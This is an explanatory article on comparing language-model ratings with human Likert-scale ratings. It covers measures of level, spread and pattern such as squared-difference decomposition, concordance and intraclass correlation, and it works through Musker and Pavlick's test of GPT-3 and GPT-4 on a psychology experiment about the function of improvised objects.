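# Comparing language model ratings with human Likert-scale ratings

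## What are the level, spread and pattern of a set of ratings?

Psychologists have learned much of what they know about attitudes and judgements by asking people to choose a number. For example, a researcher might describe a situation and ask how well a word fits it, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very well). The practice goes back to the American psychologist Rensis Likert, who set out a technique for measuring attitudes in 1932. Strictly, a Likert item is a statement followed by a row of answers from strong disagreement to strong agreement, but researchers now use the name for almost any question with a short ordered scale. A Likert rating, in this loose sense, is the number given as the answer.

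More recently, researchers have begun asking the same questions of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Some want to know whether a model understands words as people do, or whether it could stand in for human participants, as when researchers gave GPT-4 a rating experiment written for people. Others want a cheap way to grade the output of other models. In each case, the researcher has one set of ratings from people and another from the model, and has to decide how alike they are.

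The level of a set of ratings is how high they are, usually measured by their mean. The spread is how much the ratings differ from item to item, measured by the standard deviation. The pattern is which items a rater scores higher than others, and how large those gaps are relative to each other. Two sets of ratings can be similar in one of these respects and very different in another.

### Getting a number out of a model

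A person answers a rating question by circling one number. A language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a number) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. For a rating question, it might give a probability of 0.6 to "7", 0.3 to "6" and 0.1 to "5", so the researcher has to decide what counts as the model's answer.

The simplest course is to take one answer. If the software draws it at random according to those probabilities, the answer will be 7 in about six runs out of ten. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature zero the model returns its most probable answer, 7, essentially every time. A second course is to ask the same question many times and take the mean, which in this case would settle near 6.5. The third needs no repetition. The researcher reads off the probabilities, multiplies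 each number on the scale by its own probability and adds up the results: 5 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.3 + 7 × 0.6 = 6.5. (If some of the probability falls on tokens that are not on the scale, the researcher must first rescale the rest to sum to one, or the mean comes out too low.)

Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, asked eight models to rate thousands of English words on qualities such as arousal, concreteness and taste. They used the questions that human raters had answered and added a request to reply only with the number. They computed both the most probable answer and the probability-weighted mean, and reported the weighted mean because it generally correlated more strongly with the human ratings, although correlation does not measure whether the two sets of ratings have the same level.

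The choice affects the numbers. If a model can return only whole points, two items that it would separate by half a point may come out tied. Averaging repeated answers helps only if the answers vary, and sometimes they hardly do. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small, now fairly old models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 short texts three times each from 0 to 100, and used the mean of the three scores as the model's rating. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the texts and Qwen for 92.3%, so for nearly every text the mean was the same as a single answer. The weighted mean requires the model's probabilities, which not every company lets outsiders see. If a model reasons in writing before it answers, that reasoning may also have nearly determined the score before the point where the researcher reads the probabilities.

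The human figure is usually also a mean, but it averages ratings from people who may disagree with each other, while the mean of one model's repeated answers averages draws from a single set of probabilities.

The wording around the question matters too. A prompt is the whole text that the model receives. A zero-shot prompt contains instructions and the question but no worked examples, while a few-shot prompt also contains a few examples with answers, such as two practice scenarios and their ratings. The prompts that Conde and colleagues print are zero-shot because they explain the scale and its end points but include no example words with ratings.

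### Five scenarios

Suppose people rate each of five short scenarios on a scale from 1 to 7. Their mean ratings are 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2. A model rates the same scenarios, in the same order, 7, 6.5, 6, 5.5 and 5.

The model's ratings put the items in the same order as the human ratings. The gaps between ratings also have the same relative sizes, since both sets are equally spaced. The Pearson correlation, written r, measures this agreement on a scale from −1 to 1, based on how closely the points lie to a straight line on a plot of one set of ratings against the other. Here each model rating equals 4 plus half the human rating, so the five points lie exactly on a line and r = 1.

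But the two sets of ratings differ in level and spread. The human mean is 4 and the model's is 6, a gap equal to a third of the scale's 6-point range. The model's standard deviation is about 0.71, half the human value of about 1.41. The scenario that people rated 2, near the bottom of the scale, gets a 5 from the model, which is above the midpoint.

Differences in spread of this kind turn up in real data, and they can be much larger. For the concreteness of the words "bicycle" and "bid", Conde and colleagues give mean human ratings of 6.81 and 3.42. The small model Llama-3.2-3B produced 4.73 and 4.50, while GPT-4o produced 7 and 2.96. Both models put "bicycle" above "bid", as people do. But the distance between the words is 3.39 points for people, 0.23 for Llama and 4.04 for GPT-4o, so one model nearly erases a difference that the other slightly exaggerates. (They picked these two words to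 illustrate how models differ, so the pair is no guide to how either model does on the whole list.)

### Splitting the gap into three parts

The mean squared difference sums up in a single number how far apart two sets of ratings are. It is the average, across all items, of the squared difference between the model's rating and the people's. In the five-scenario example, the differences are 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. Their squares add up to 22.5, so the mean squared difference is 4.5.

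This number breaks up exactly into a part for level, a part for spread and a part for pattern:

mean squared difference = (difference of means)² + (difference of standard deviations)² + 2 · SD₁ · SD₂ · (1 − r)

For any set of numbers, the mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance. The mean squared difference between two sets of ratings is therefore the squared gap between their means plus the variance of the item-by-item differences. That variance equals SD₁² + SD₂² − 2 · r · SD₁ · SD₂, or equivalently (SD₁ − SD₂)² + 2 · SD₁ · SD₂ · (1 − r). The identity is exact if the standard deviations are computed by dividing by the number of items, but many statistics programs divide by one less than that number.

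For the five scenarios, the level part is 2² = 4, the spread part is (1.41 − 0.71)², or 0.5, and the pattern part is zero because r = 1. The sum is 4 + 0.5 + 0 = 4.5, as expected, and level accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the disagreement.

Kobayashi and Salam (2000), in *Comparing Simulated and Measured Values Using Mean Squared Deviation and its Components*, proposed the formula for checking the output of scientific simulations against measurements, where the usual practice was to report a correlation and a regression line. They favored it because its parts add up to the mean squared deviation. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Correlation Plateau*, prove the same identity for machine-learning systems that predict a number. They report that the squared error of such systems often keeps falling during training long after the correlation has stopped improving. Part of their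 explanation is that training can keep reducing the error by adjusting the mean and standard deviation of the predictions, which does not change the correlation.

A small mean squared difference does not prove a good match either. The table adds two more imaginary models to the first, with the human ratings still at 6, 5, 4, 3, 2.

| Model's ratings | Level part | Spread part | Pattern part | Mean squared difference | Pearson correlation |
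|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 6.5, 6, 5.5, 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 5, 6, 3, 4, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | undefined |

The model in the middle row matches the human ratings in level and spread but swaps two pairs of neighbours. Its correlation with the human ratings is lower than the original model's, but its squared difference is far smaller. The model in the bottom row answers 4 to everything, so it does not distinguish the scenarios at all, yet its squared difference is less than half that of the model with the perfect pattern. The pattern part of its squared difference is zero only because the formula multiplies that part by both spreads and the model's own spread is zero, so a report of the total alone would hide the model's failure to distinguish the scenarios.

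### What correlation leaves out

Adding a constant to all of a model's ratings, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change their Pearson correlation with the human ratings. This is why the correlation is 1 in the five-scenario example, and would still be 1 if the model had answered 6.9, 6.8, 6.7, 6.6 and 6.5.

The Spearman correlation leaves out more, because it uses only the order of the ratings. It is the Pearson correlation of their ranks (highest, second highest and so on). A model that rated the scenarios 7, 6.9, 6.8, 6.7 and 1 would have a Spearman correlation of 1 with the human ratings, even though it rated four of the scenarios almost the same and the fifth far lower. The Pearson correlation would drop to about 0.74.

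The two coefficients also weigh items differently. Conde and colleagues note that Pearson depends mostly on items far from the mean, while Spearman gives every item equal weight and so may magnify small differences among items with similar ratings. Few English words have much to do with taste or smell, so most ratings on those scales are near zero. On these scales, the models' Pearson correlations with people were considerably higher than their Spearman correlations, because the models were better at picking out the few words strongly related to taste or smell than at ordering the many that are barely related. Conde and colleagues advise computing both coefficients, which seems right, but even together they give no information about level because both measure pattern.

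Medical statisticians argued forcefully in the 1980s that a high correlation is not the same as agreement. The classic statement is *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986), though Bland and Altman had already made the case in a statistical journal three years earlier. They were writing for doctors who wanted to know whether a new instrument could replace an old one, and who routinely reported r as a measure of agreement. Bland and Altman wrote that it is "no such thing". Two instruments correlate perfectly if their readings fall on any straight line, but agree perfectly only if that line is the line of equality, where both give the same number. Their example is a skinfold caliper, which measures a double thickness of fat. If its readings are plotted against half those readings, the correlation is 1, even though every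 value on one axis is twice the value on the other.

Bland measured how fast 17 colleagues and relatives could breathe out, using a large and a small version of the same kind of meter. The correlation between the two meters' readings was 0.94, and their average difference was only 2.1 litres a minute, a negligible overall bias. For an individual, though, the small meter might read from about 80 litres a minute below the large one to 76 above, which Bland and Altman judged unacceptable for clinical use.

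They also object that correlation depends on how varied the items are. The correlation was 0.88 among people who scored below 500 litres a minute on the meter and 0.90 among those who scored above it, both lower than the 0.94 for everyone together. They remark that it would be absurd to conclude that the meters agree less well within each group than across the whole sample. Similarly, if a researcher chooses scenarios that range from saintly to monstrous, the ratings of almost any two sensible raters will correlate highly.

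Bland and Altman instead proposed plotting the difference between the two readings against their average. For the five scenarios, the plot would show the model 1 point above the people on the highest-rated scenario and 3 points above them on the lowest. The slope would show that the model's ratings have a narrower spread, which a correlation cannot show. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives a similar example, based on slightly modified data, in which one rater scores higher than the other at the low end of the scale and lower at the high end, yet the Spearman correlation is 0.94.

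### Coefficients that count level

Signed bias is the simplest measure of level. It is the average of the model's rating minus the human rating across all items, with the plus and minus signs kept. In the five-scenario example it is +2. Tiwari found a bias of +23.04 points out of 100 for LLaMA-3-8B and +9.54 for Qwen2.5-7B, so both models rated higher on average than the nine human annotators. The mean absolute error, which ignores the signs, was 27.71 for LLaMA. These two figures imply that over 90% of LLaMA's total error came from scoring too high. The pattern was also poor, with a Pearson correlation of only 0.275, so the models had problems with order as well as level, and their results show that a consistent rater can still be inaccurate.

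A weakness of signed bias is that errors in opposite directions cancel. If the model had rated the five scenarios 5, 4.5, 4, 3.5 and 3, its bias would be zero, but its spread would still be half that of the human ratings.

The concordance correlation coefficient, which the statistician Lawrence Lin introduced in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989), combines level, spread and pattern in one figure. It measures how closely the points gather around the 45-degree line through the origin, which is Bland and Altman's line of equality, and its formula is

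concordance = 2 · r · SD₁ · SD₂ / (SD₁² + SD₂² + (difference of means)²)

For the five scenarios, the top of the fraction is 2 and the bottom is 2 + 0.5 + 4 = 6.5, so the concordance is about 0.31, while the Pearson correlation is 1. The bottom is the expected mean squared difference between two raters with these means and spreads but no correlation. The actual mean squared difference is 4.5, and the concordance is the proportion by which it falls below the expected one, 1 − 4.5/6.5. The middle model in the table scores 0.8. The model that always answers 4 scores zero, which seems a fairer measure of it than its squared difference.

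Psychologists and medical researchers more often use the intraclass correlation. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, explain it by modelling each rating as the sum of an overall mean, the item's departure from that mean, a rater bias that is the same for every item, and noise. The "absolute agreement" form is the variance between items divided by the sum of the item, bias and noise variances. The "consistency" form leaves the bias variance out of that sum, so a rater who always scores two points high does not lower the correlation.

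The five scenarios give 0.80 for consistency and about 0.36 for absolute agreement. The second value is close to the concordance of 0.31, and the gap between them, which comes from small differences in how the formulas average, shrinks as the number of items grows. Consistency is below 1 even though the pattern is perfect, because the consistency form allows for a shift but not for a stretch. People rate neighbouring scenarios a full point apart while the model rates them half a point apart, and the formula counts that difference as noise.

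Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both the consistency and agreement forms whenever there is bias, and they treat a consistency value well above the agreement value as a sign of bias. This is good advice for comparing models with people, as long as readers know which form each value comes from. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count ten forms of the coefficient and ask authors to specify the one they used. Reporting only "ICC = 0.80" for the five-scenario model would be accurate, but readers would not see the two-point gap.

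The absolute-agreement form of the intraclass correlation depends on the choice of items, as Pearson correlation does. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, used it to compare the average ratings of six models with those of twelve graduate students, preferring it because Pearson correlation ignores shifts in how raters use a scale. On a 0–5 scale, the average error was 10.0% of the scale's length for judging summaries and 10.2% for judging how similar two sentences are, but the intraclass correlations were 0.582 and 0.905. The coefficient measures error relative to the variation between items, so an error of a given size lowers it more when the items are close together. A low value therefore does not by itself mean that the ratings are far apart in points.

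Whether these differences matter depends on what the ratings are for. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* gives an example. If a researcher wants to find the most and least attractive faces in a set, it matters little that one rater gives higher scores than another, as long as both rank the faces in the same order. But if the researcher wants to keep every face above a fixed score, which faces are kept depends on the level of the ratings. With a cut-off at the midpoint of 4, people would put two of the five scenarios above the line and the model would put all five above it.

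A steady gap in level is also perhaps easier to correct than scattered large errors. Vail, Cicconet and colleagues (2026) built a system of language models that rates the severity of depression and anxiety from recorded interviews. In *ADAPTS*, they argue that a later correction may remove a systematic offset, whereas large isolated errors may point to invented evidence or brittle reasoning. They attribute steady offsets to "stable but miscalibrated thresholds", where a threshold is the strength of judgement at which a rater moves from one point on the scale to the next. On that reading, a model could assess a patient's symptoms as being as severe as the clinician does and still give a higher rating.

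## What happened when GPT-4 took a rating experiment written for people?

In *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4*, Musker and Pavlick (2023) gave two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and the then new GPT-4, an experiment that psychologists had written for people almost twenty years earlier. GPT-4's ratings rose and fell from story to story much as people's had, but at a different level. Musker and Pavlick suggested a similar explanation for this gap, that the model and the people might simply be using the scale differently.

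Both models are now obsolete, so the results don't show what current systems can do. The case is still useful because Musker and Pavlick printed their full prompts, including the worked examples, so readers can trace where many of the numbers came from.

### The theory and the stories

The experiment concerns artifacts, which are objects that people make and use, such as mops. *Assessing the Causal Structure of Function* (Chaigneau, Barsalou and Sloman, 2004) tries to explain how people decide what an object's function is. Earlier theories mostly emphasized either what an object physically allows someone to do or what its maker or user intends. The paper's theory, HIPE, combines these. The letters stand for the object's design history, the intentions of the people involved, the object's physical structure and the events that occur when someone uses it.

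HIPE arranges these factors in a chain of causes. An object's design history, meaning the reason it was made, shapes its structure, and the user's goal shapes the user's action. Structure and action together are the immediate causes of the outcome, while design history and goal are distant causes.

Suppose a reader already knows that an object is a bundle of thick cloth on a stick, and that John pressed the cloth against a puddle. The theory predicts that it should then matter little whether Jane built the object for mopping or the cloth got stuck to the stick by accident. In the theory's strict form, distant causes have no effect once the immediate causes are fully specified. They matter when the immediate causes are unclear, because people use them to guess what the object is like or what the user did.

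Chaigneau and colleagues tested this with short stories about an improvised mop, pencil and whistle. In the baseline story about the mop, Jane wants to wipe up a spill and makes an object from thick cloth and a four-foot stick. Later John wants to wipe up a spill, finds the object and presses the cloth end against the water. Each compromised story changes only one of the four factors. In the compromised-history story, the cloth and stick become attached by accident while Jane is clearing out the attic. In the compromised-structure story, the stick carries plastic bags instead of cloth. In the compromised-goal story, John grabs the object absent-mindedly while looking for food. In the compromised-action story, he presses the bare wooden end against the water.

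The participants answered three kinds of question on a scale from 1 to 7. The causal question asked how likely it was that John wiped up the spill. The function question asked whether the story illustrated the function of a mop, and the naming question asked whether it was appropriate to call the object a mop.

For the first two questions, the human ratings fit the theory well. A bad structure or a wrong action lowered the mean rating by 2.6 to 3.7 points, while an accidental history or an absent-minded user lowered it by at most 0.8. For naming, structure mattered far more than anything else. Musker and Pavlick find this reasonable, because using a bowl as a spoon does less to stop it being a bowl than flattening it does. In *Is the Centrality of Design History Function an Effect of Causal Knowledge?*, Puebla-Ramírez and Chaigneau (2011) had 24 students judge the names of invented objects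 such as a "fish-catcher". Physical structure again had the largest influence, design history had a smaller one, and the user's goal and action had no significant effect.

### Seven practice answers

Before they got to the mop, the human participants read several practice stories and discussed their ratings with each other to get used to the scale. Musker and Pavlick had the practice stories but no record of the participants' ratings, so they answered the questions themselves and put their own answers in the prompt. This produced a few-shot prompt with an introduction of about 900 words.

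| Practice story | Question | Answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| John picks up and browses the book Jane was reading | Will Jane be mad at John? | 1 |
| John complains of hunger while a tired Jane watches television | Will Jane be mad at John? | 2 |
| John stains Jane's new outfit with a permanent marker | Will Jane be mad at John? | 7 |
| Jane makes a tool with three prongs, and John loosens soil with it | Is it a gardening fork? | 6 |
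| John waves around a ball-shaped piece of scrap metal with a handle | Is it a gardening fork? | 1 |
| John squeezes a piece of twisted scrap wire | Is it a hanger? | 2 |
| Jane shapes a wire like a pair of shoulders, and John hangs a T-shirt on it | Is it a hanger? | 7 |

(The last four questions are those for the naming task. For the other two tasks, Musker and Pavlick changed them to match.)

None of the seven answers is a 3, 4 or 5. Musker and Pavlick first answered the practice questions with "yes" or "no" for another version of the experiment, then changed each "no" to a 1 or a 2 and each "yes" to a 6 or a 7. In the four examples about objects, either everything about the object is right or almost everything is wrong. These examples show a model what belongs at each end of the scale, but they don't include a story with only one flaw, and every compromised story has only one.

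Like GPT-4, Puebla-Ramírez and Chaigneau's students practised only on extremes. They were given two training stories about a hammer, one with every factor in order and one with every factor compromised. But the students rated the stories themselves, while GPT-4 received numbers that two researchers had chosen.

The scale's labels may also have affected the ratings. The prompt defined 1 as "not at all" and 7 as "very well", which suits a question about how well a story illustrates a function but is an odd fit for "Is it likely that John wiped up the water spill?"

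After the practice stories, the model rated the baseline story and then the compromised ones in random order. Musker and Pavlick added each rating to the prompt before presenting the next story, because people remember their earlier answers. The baseline rating therefore became, in effect, an eighth worked example, supplied by the model itself. If that rating was high or low by chance, the later ones may well have followed it.

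The researchers collected ten GPT-4 ratings for each question about each story, in two runs of five with different random orders. They set the temperature to 0.7, so GPT-4 could give different ratings when asked the same question again.

### How closely GPT-4 followed the human pattern

*Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in LLMs* (Musker and Pavlick, 2024), a later conference version of the study, includes a table that gives, for people and for each model, the differences between mean ratings. The table shows how many points each kind of flaw took off the baseline rating when the models used the 1 to 7 scale.

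| Question | Rater | History | Goal | Action | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | People | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Causal | GPT-4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Causal | GPT-3 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Function | People | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Function | GPT-4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Function | GPT-3 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Naming | People | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Naming | GPT-4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
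| Naming | GPT-3 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 2.7 |

GPT-4's drops were close to the human ones, differing by about a third of a point on average and by 0.9 at most. Like people, it gave the most weight to action and structure for the causal and function questions, and to structure for naming. The average drop was 1.65 points for people and 1.84 for GPT-4, so the model spread its ratings about as widely as people did.

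An accidental history lowered GPT-3's ratings of an object by 4.0 to 5.5 points, compared with less than one point in the human ratings. HIPE predicts that structure should matter more than history and action more than goal, which gives six comparisons across the three questions. GPT-3 got three of them right, as many as expected from guessing. A lack of basic knowledge about the objects doesn't explain this, since Musker and Pavlick asked GPT-3 15 simple questions about mops, pencils and whistles and marked only one answer as incorrect.

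The Spearman correlation with the human data was 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.67 for GPT-3. Musker and Pavlick evidently correlated differences between ratings, not the ratings themselves. Each question has five mean ratings, one for each kind of story, which give ten differences between pairs of stories. Ranking the ten human differences for each question reproduces the correlations they report between the human answers to different questions: 0.99 for causal and function, 0.64 for causal and naming, and 0.60 for function and naming.

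Like any correlation, the 0.92 would be the same if GPT-4 had rated every story a point higher or lower than people did. Using differences also hides a shift that affects only one of the three questions. The 30 differences come from only 15 mean ratings, so the correlation is based on less data than it might seem.

The table of drops also doesn't show whether people and GPT-4 gave similar baseline ratings. On the causal question, the largest drop was 3.6 points for people and 3.7 for GPT-4. Since no rating can be below 1, the baseline rating must have been at least 4.6 for people and at least 4.7 for GPT-4. Both could be as high as 7, so either one could be more than two points above the other.

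### Yes or no instead of a number

Musker and Pavlick also ran the experiment with yes/no answers, using the proportion of "yes" as the rating. GPT-4's correlation with people fell from 0.92 on the 1 to 7 scale to 0.88, while GPT-3's rose from 0.67 to 0.81. This narrowed the gap between the models from 0.25 to 0.07, so a researcher who had used only the yes/no version would have found them fairly similar.

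The loss for GPT-4 occurred because a yes/no question has a single threshold, so a small doubt that would lower a rating from 7 to 6 leaves the answer at "yes". On the causal question, GPT-4 never answered "yes" when the action or the structure was wrong, but it always did when only the goal was wrong, although people had taken 0.8 points off for the goal. With the longer scale, the small effects of history and goal reappeared.

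Musker and Pavlick suspect that GPT-3 could not use a numeric scale competently. In their first attempt, they gave it one story about the mop at a time, with no practice stories, and asked for a rating from 1 to 7. It mostly answered 3, 4 or 5, whatever the story. Its answers also differed significantly when the scale ran from 1 to 20 or from 1 to 100. Musker and Pavlick dropped this version before trying the pencil or the whistle.

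With the long introduction and the practice answers, GPT-3 used nearly the whole scale. Its 5.5-point drop on the function question is possible only if the baseline averaged at least 6.5 and the compromised-history stories at most 1.5. Something in the longer prompt clearly widened the spread. The seven practice answers of 1, 2, 6 and 7 are an obvious candidate, but the longer prompt also had different instructions and labels and included the model's own earlier ratings. GPT-3 often gave its ratings near the ends of the scale to the wrong stories.

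Even GPT-3's improvement to 0.81 with yes/no answers deserves some suspicion. Musker and Pavlick tried five other ways of presenting the stories to GPT-3, including shortening them, adding a "maybe" option and asking it to rank them, and got correlations between 0.28 and 0.5. In the yes/no version, GPT-3 also answered all three questions in almost the same way, with correlations of at least 0.93 between them, while people and GPT-4 clearly answered the naming question differently from the other two.

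### The second experiment and the gap in level

The human data do not quite fit the strict form of the theory, since history and goal had small effects even when structure and action were intact, possibly because a short story never specifies the immediate causes completely and readers use the distant ones to fill in the rest. A second experiment examined these small effects by comparing the baseline with stories that compromised the history, the goal or both. It averaged the causal and function ratings over the three objects.

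Chaigneau and colleagues had found five differences in people's ratings. Ratings were below the baseline when the history, the goal, or both were compromised, and they were lower with both compromised than with either one alone. Musker and Pavlick found all five differences in GPT-4's ratings too, but its ratings differed from the human ones in level, which they call "absolute magnitude". Musker and Pavlick plotted the mean ratings in a bar chart, but their text does not give the size or direction of the gap.

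In the 2024 version, Musker and Pavlick added Falcon-40B, a model from the Technology Innovation Institute, and also reported GPT-3's results on the second experiment. GPT-3 showed all five differences, while Falcon showed none of them reliably. This reversed their ranking from the first experiment, where GPT-3 did poorly and Falcon made all six predicted comparisons correctly in both answer formats. Falcon and GPT-4 both date from 2023, and there appears to be no published rerun of these stories on models from 2025 or 2026.

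### Very small p-values from one model

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were really no difference. The five human differences were significant at p ≤ 0.01. For GPT-4, Musker and Pavlick report p ≤ 0.0005 for every comparison. The two tests measure different things, so these results don't show that the effects were more certain in the model than in people.

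GPT-4's test used 60 ratings for each kind of story, all from one model. There were ten ratings for each of two questions about each of three objects. Suppose the model rates the baseline 7 in 54 cases and 6 in the other six, and rates the compromised history 6 in 54 cases and 7 in the other six. The means are 6.9 and 6.1, a difference of 0.8. Because the ratings hardly vary, the standard error of that difference is only about 0.055. The t value is the difference divided by its standard error, here about 14.5, and a larger t value means a smaller p-value. Musker and Pavlick's t values for GPT-4 ran from 8.9 to 27.2.

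If the researcher now draws 600 ratings per story instead of 60 and the proportions stay the same, t rises to about 46 and the p-value becomes far smaller. But the extra ratings only improve the estimate of how this model responds to this prompt, so the small p-value is evidence that the same model would show the effect again if given the same prompt. In a study with people, each additional participant is a new person with different habits and opinions. A small p-value from many participants is therefore evidence that other people from the same population would show the effect.

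Even that may be generous, because the usual test treats the ratings as independent. GPT-4 gave its ratings in batches of five, and the same earlier ratings in the prompt could have affected every rating in a batch.

GPT-3's results are a good reason not to treat large t values as a sign of similarity to people. In the 2024 version, its t values were larger than GPT-4's in three of the five comparisons. Yet in the first experiment, GPT-3 took 4.0 to 5.5 points off for an accidental history, while people took off less than one. A model whose ratings consistently shift too much will still produce very small p-values.

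To learn how far the result extends, a researcher would have to vary the things that might change it, such as the wording, the order of the stories, the practice answers, the objects and the model. Musker and Pavlick acknowledge that three objects are few and that results could differ with others, though this limitation also applies to the human data.

### Was it only a difference in calibration?

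Musker and Pavlick write that the gap in level "may be due to the different calibration" of people and GPT-4, meaning that the two might have made similar judgements but given them different numbers. The people had got used to the scale by discussing the practice stories, while GPT-4 had seen only the two researchers' answers. They thought these answers were enough for the model to use the scale meaningfully, but gave no reason to expect its numbers to match the original participants'.

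This explanation seems sensible and fits the five differences. If GPT-4 judged the stories as people did but reported its judgements on a shifted scale, every rating would move and the stories would keep their order, which is roughly what happened. A later section discusses how much we can conclude from the order.

But a real difference in judgement could produce the same result. In all four versions of the story, GPT-4 might have been more confident than people were that the improvised mop worked, or might have thought it a worse example of a mop. Its ratings would then have been higher or lower throughout, but in the same order. The study can't separate these explanations, because GPT-4 gave every numeric rating after the same seven practice answers.

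The first experiment offers a partial check. Averaged over the causal and function questions, people's ratings dropped by 0.3 points for an accidental history and 0.75 for an absent-minded user. GPT-4's dropped by 0.95 and 0.9. The user's inattention therefore lowered people's ratings more than twice as much as the accidental history did, while the two lowered GPT-4's ratings about equally. Shifting the whole scale or stretching it evenly could not cause this difference, because the ratio between the two drops would stay the same.

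An uneven scale could explain the discrepancy. If GPT-4 gave a 7 only to flawless stories and a 6 to any story with a slight flaw, both flaws would lower the rating by one point even if GPT-4 considered one of them worse. The practice answers might encourage this, since they include a 6 and two 7s but no rating just below 6. The discrepancy is also small enough that it could be partly noise. So the check does not refute the calibration explanation, but it suggests that GPT-4 and people differ by more than a simple shift.

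The stories can be read in different ways. In the compromised-action story about the whistle, John whispers his dog's name into a shell instead of blowing into it. The dog is not supposed to come, but a dog might well come on hearing its name, and GPT-3 answered that it would. When Musker and Pavlick replaced the name with a random word, GPT-3 changed its answer. They note that people and models may differ in how sensitive they are to such flaws. The compromised-history stories, which matter more for the gap because the second experiment used them, still mention "the object that Jane had made" even though it came about by accident. A rater who took those words at face value would have less reason to lower the rating, which would be a difference in reading rather than in scale use.

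Musker and Pavlick could have tested this more directly, with little extra effort, by rerunning the second experiment with practice answers such as 2, 3, 6, 5, 2, 3 and 6. If GPT-4's ratings had moved while the differences between stories stayed much the same, the practice answers must have helped to set the overall level of its ratings. But to show that they caused the original gap, Musker and Pavlick would have had to give new human participants the same seven answers that GPT-4 saw before they rated the stories.

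## What can the absolute level of a rating mean?

Musker and Pavlick could attribute the gap between GPT-4's ratings and people's ratings to how they use the scale because a 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 has no fixed meaning, unlike a length of 6 centimetres. When a rater gives a story a 6 for how well it illustrates the function of a mop, that rating depends on what the rater compares the story with and how good a story must be to get a 6 instead of a 5. Psychologists who compare groups of people faced this problem long before anyone gave a questionnaire to a language model.

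### Is 9 larger than 221?

The best-known demonstration is a 1999 paper by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum, *How to show that 9 > 221*. Birnbaum asked people to rate how large a number is, from 1 ("very very small") to 10 ("very very large"). One group rated only the number 9, giving it a mean of 5.13, and a separate group rated only 221, giving it a mean of 3.10. Presumably nobody in either group believed that 9 is larger than 221. Birnbaum's explanation was that people compared 9 with other single-digit numbers, among which it is large, and 221 with other three-digit numbers, among which it is small.

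For this pair of numbers, the explanation was mostly wrong. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, repeated the experiment with 444 people. On Birnbaum's scale, 9 again got a higher mean rating than 221 (6.10 versus 4.51). But when people dragged a slider with no numbers on it, the order reversed, with means of 2.61 for 9 and 3.79 for 221 (the software converted slider positions to a range from 1 to 10).

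More than half of the people who rated the number 9 on the numbered scale answered "9". They had apparently read "10 = very very large" as describing the number 10 rather than a rating of 10, so they gave the number itself as its rating. People rating 221 could not do this because the scale stopped at 10. On a scale from 1 to 1,000, where people could make this mistake with both numbers, the mean rating was about 29 for 9 and about 218 for 221.

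Birnbaum's general warning still holds, because Leong and colleagues found two new cases on the slider, where this confusion is impossible. People rated 9 higher than 009, the same number (2.43 against 1.94), and −2 higher than 2 (2.37 against 1.58). The leading zeros suggest a comparison with three-digit numbers, and the minus sign suggests one with negative numbers, which makes −2 seem less small. The result for −2 is the stronger of the two, because the gap between 9 and 009 was modest.

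A comparison between people and a language model has the same design, since one group of ratings comes from people and the other from the model. Both rate the same items, but this helps only if both compare each item with the same things. When someone is asked whether Jane's cloth on a stick is a mop, the question leaves open whether to compare it with mops in a shop or with other things people improvise from what they find in an attic. (The section on warm-up examples covers range-frequency theory, an account of how the surrounding items affect a rating.) Leong and colleagues' reversal also shows how much the answer format matters. If a model answers on a different scale from the one people used, a gap in level is very hard to interpret.

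### Tall in one country, short in another

Whole groups of people may also have different standards of comparison. *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (Heine, Lehman and colleagues, 2002) calls this the reference-group effect and illustrates it with height. If men average 5 feet 8 inches in one country and 6 feet in another, a man of 5 feet 9 in the first will probably feel a little tall, and a man of 5 feet 11 in the second a little short. If both rate their height on a scale from 1 to 7, the shorter man may well give the higher number.

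Heine and colleagues tried to explain why questionnaire scores often don't match expert opinion about collectivism, the tendency to put a group's goals above one's own. Scholars in many fields describe East Asians as more collectivist than North Americans, and 14 academic specialists on Japan largely agreed when they went through a standard questionnaire item by item. But when Heine and colleagues reviewed 76 published comparisons of average questionnaire scores, only 42 went in the expected direction, hardly more than the 38 that chance would produce.

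They then recruited people who knew both cultures: 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese students on exchange in Canada. Each person filled in the questionnaire three times, once in its usual form, once with every item beginning "Compared to most Japanese" and once with "Compared to most North Americans". When people compared themselves with the other culture, the Canadians scored higher on independence and the Japanese scored higher on interdependence, as the specialists would expect. When they compared themselves with their compatriots, the difference in independence disappeared, and the Canadians scored higher on interdependence. The people and the items were the same, so the change must have come from the comparison group named in the wording.

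Heine and colleagues acknowledge that those answers could partly reflect stereotypes about the two countries, so in a further study they named no group. Canadians of European and Asian descent, who presumably share a standard because they live in the same country, differed in the expected direction. Canadians as a whole, however, scored higher than Japanese on both independence and interdependence, which was not the expected pattern.

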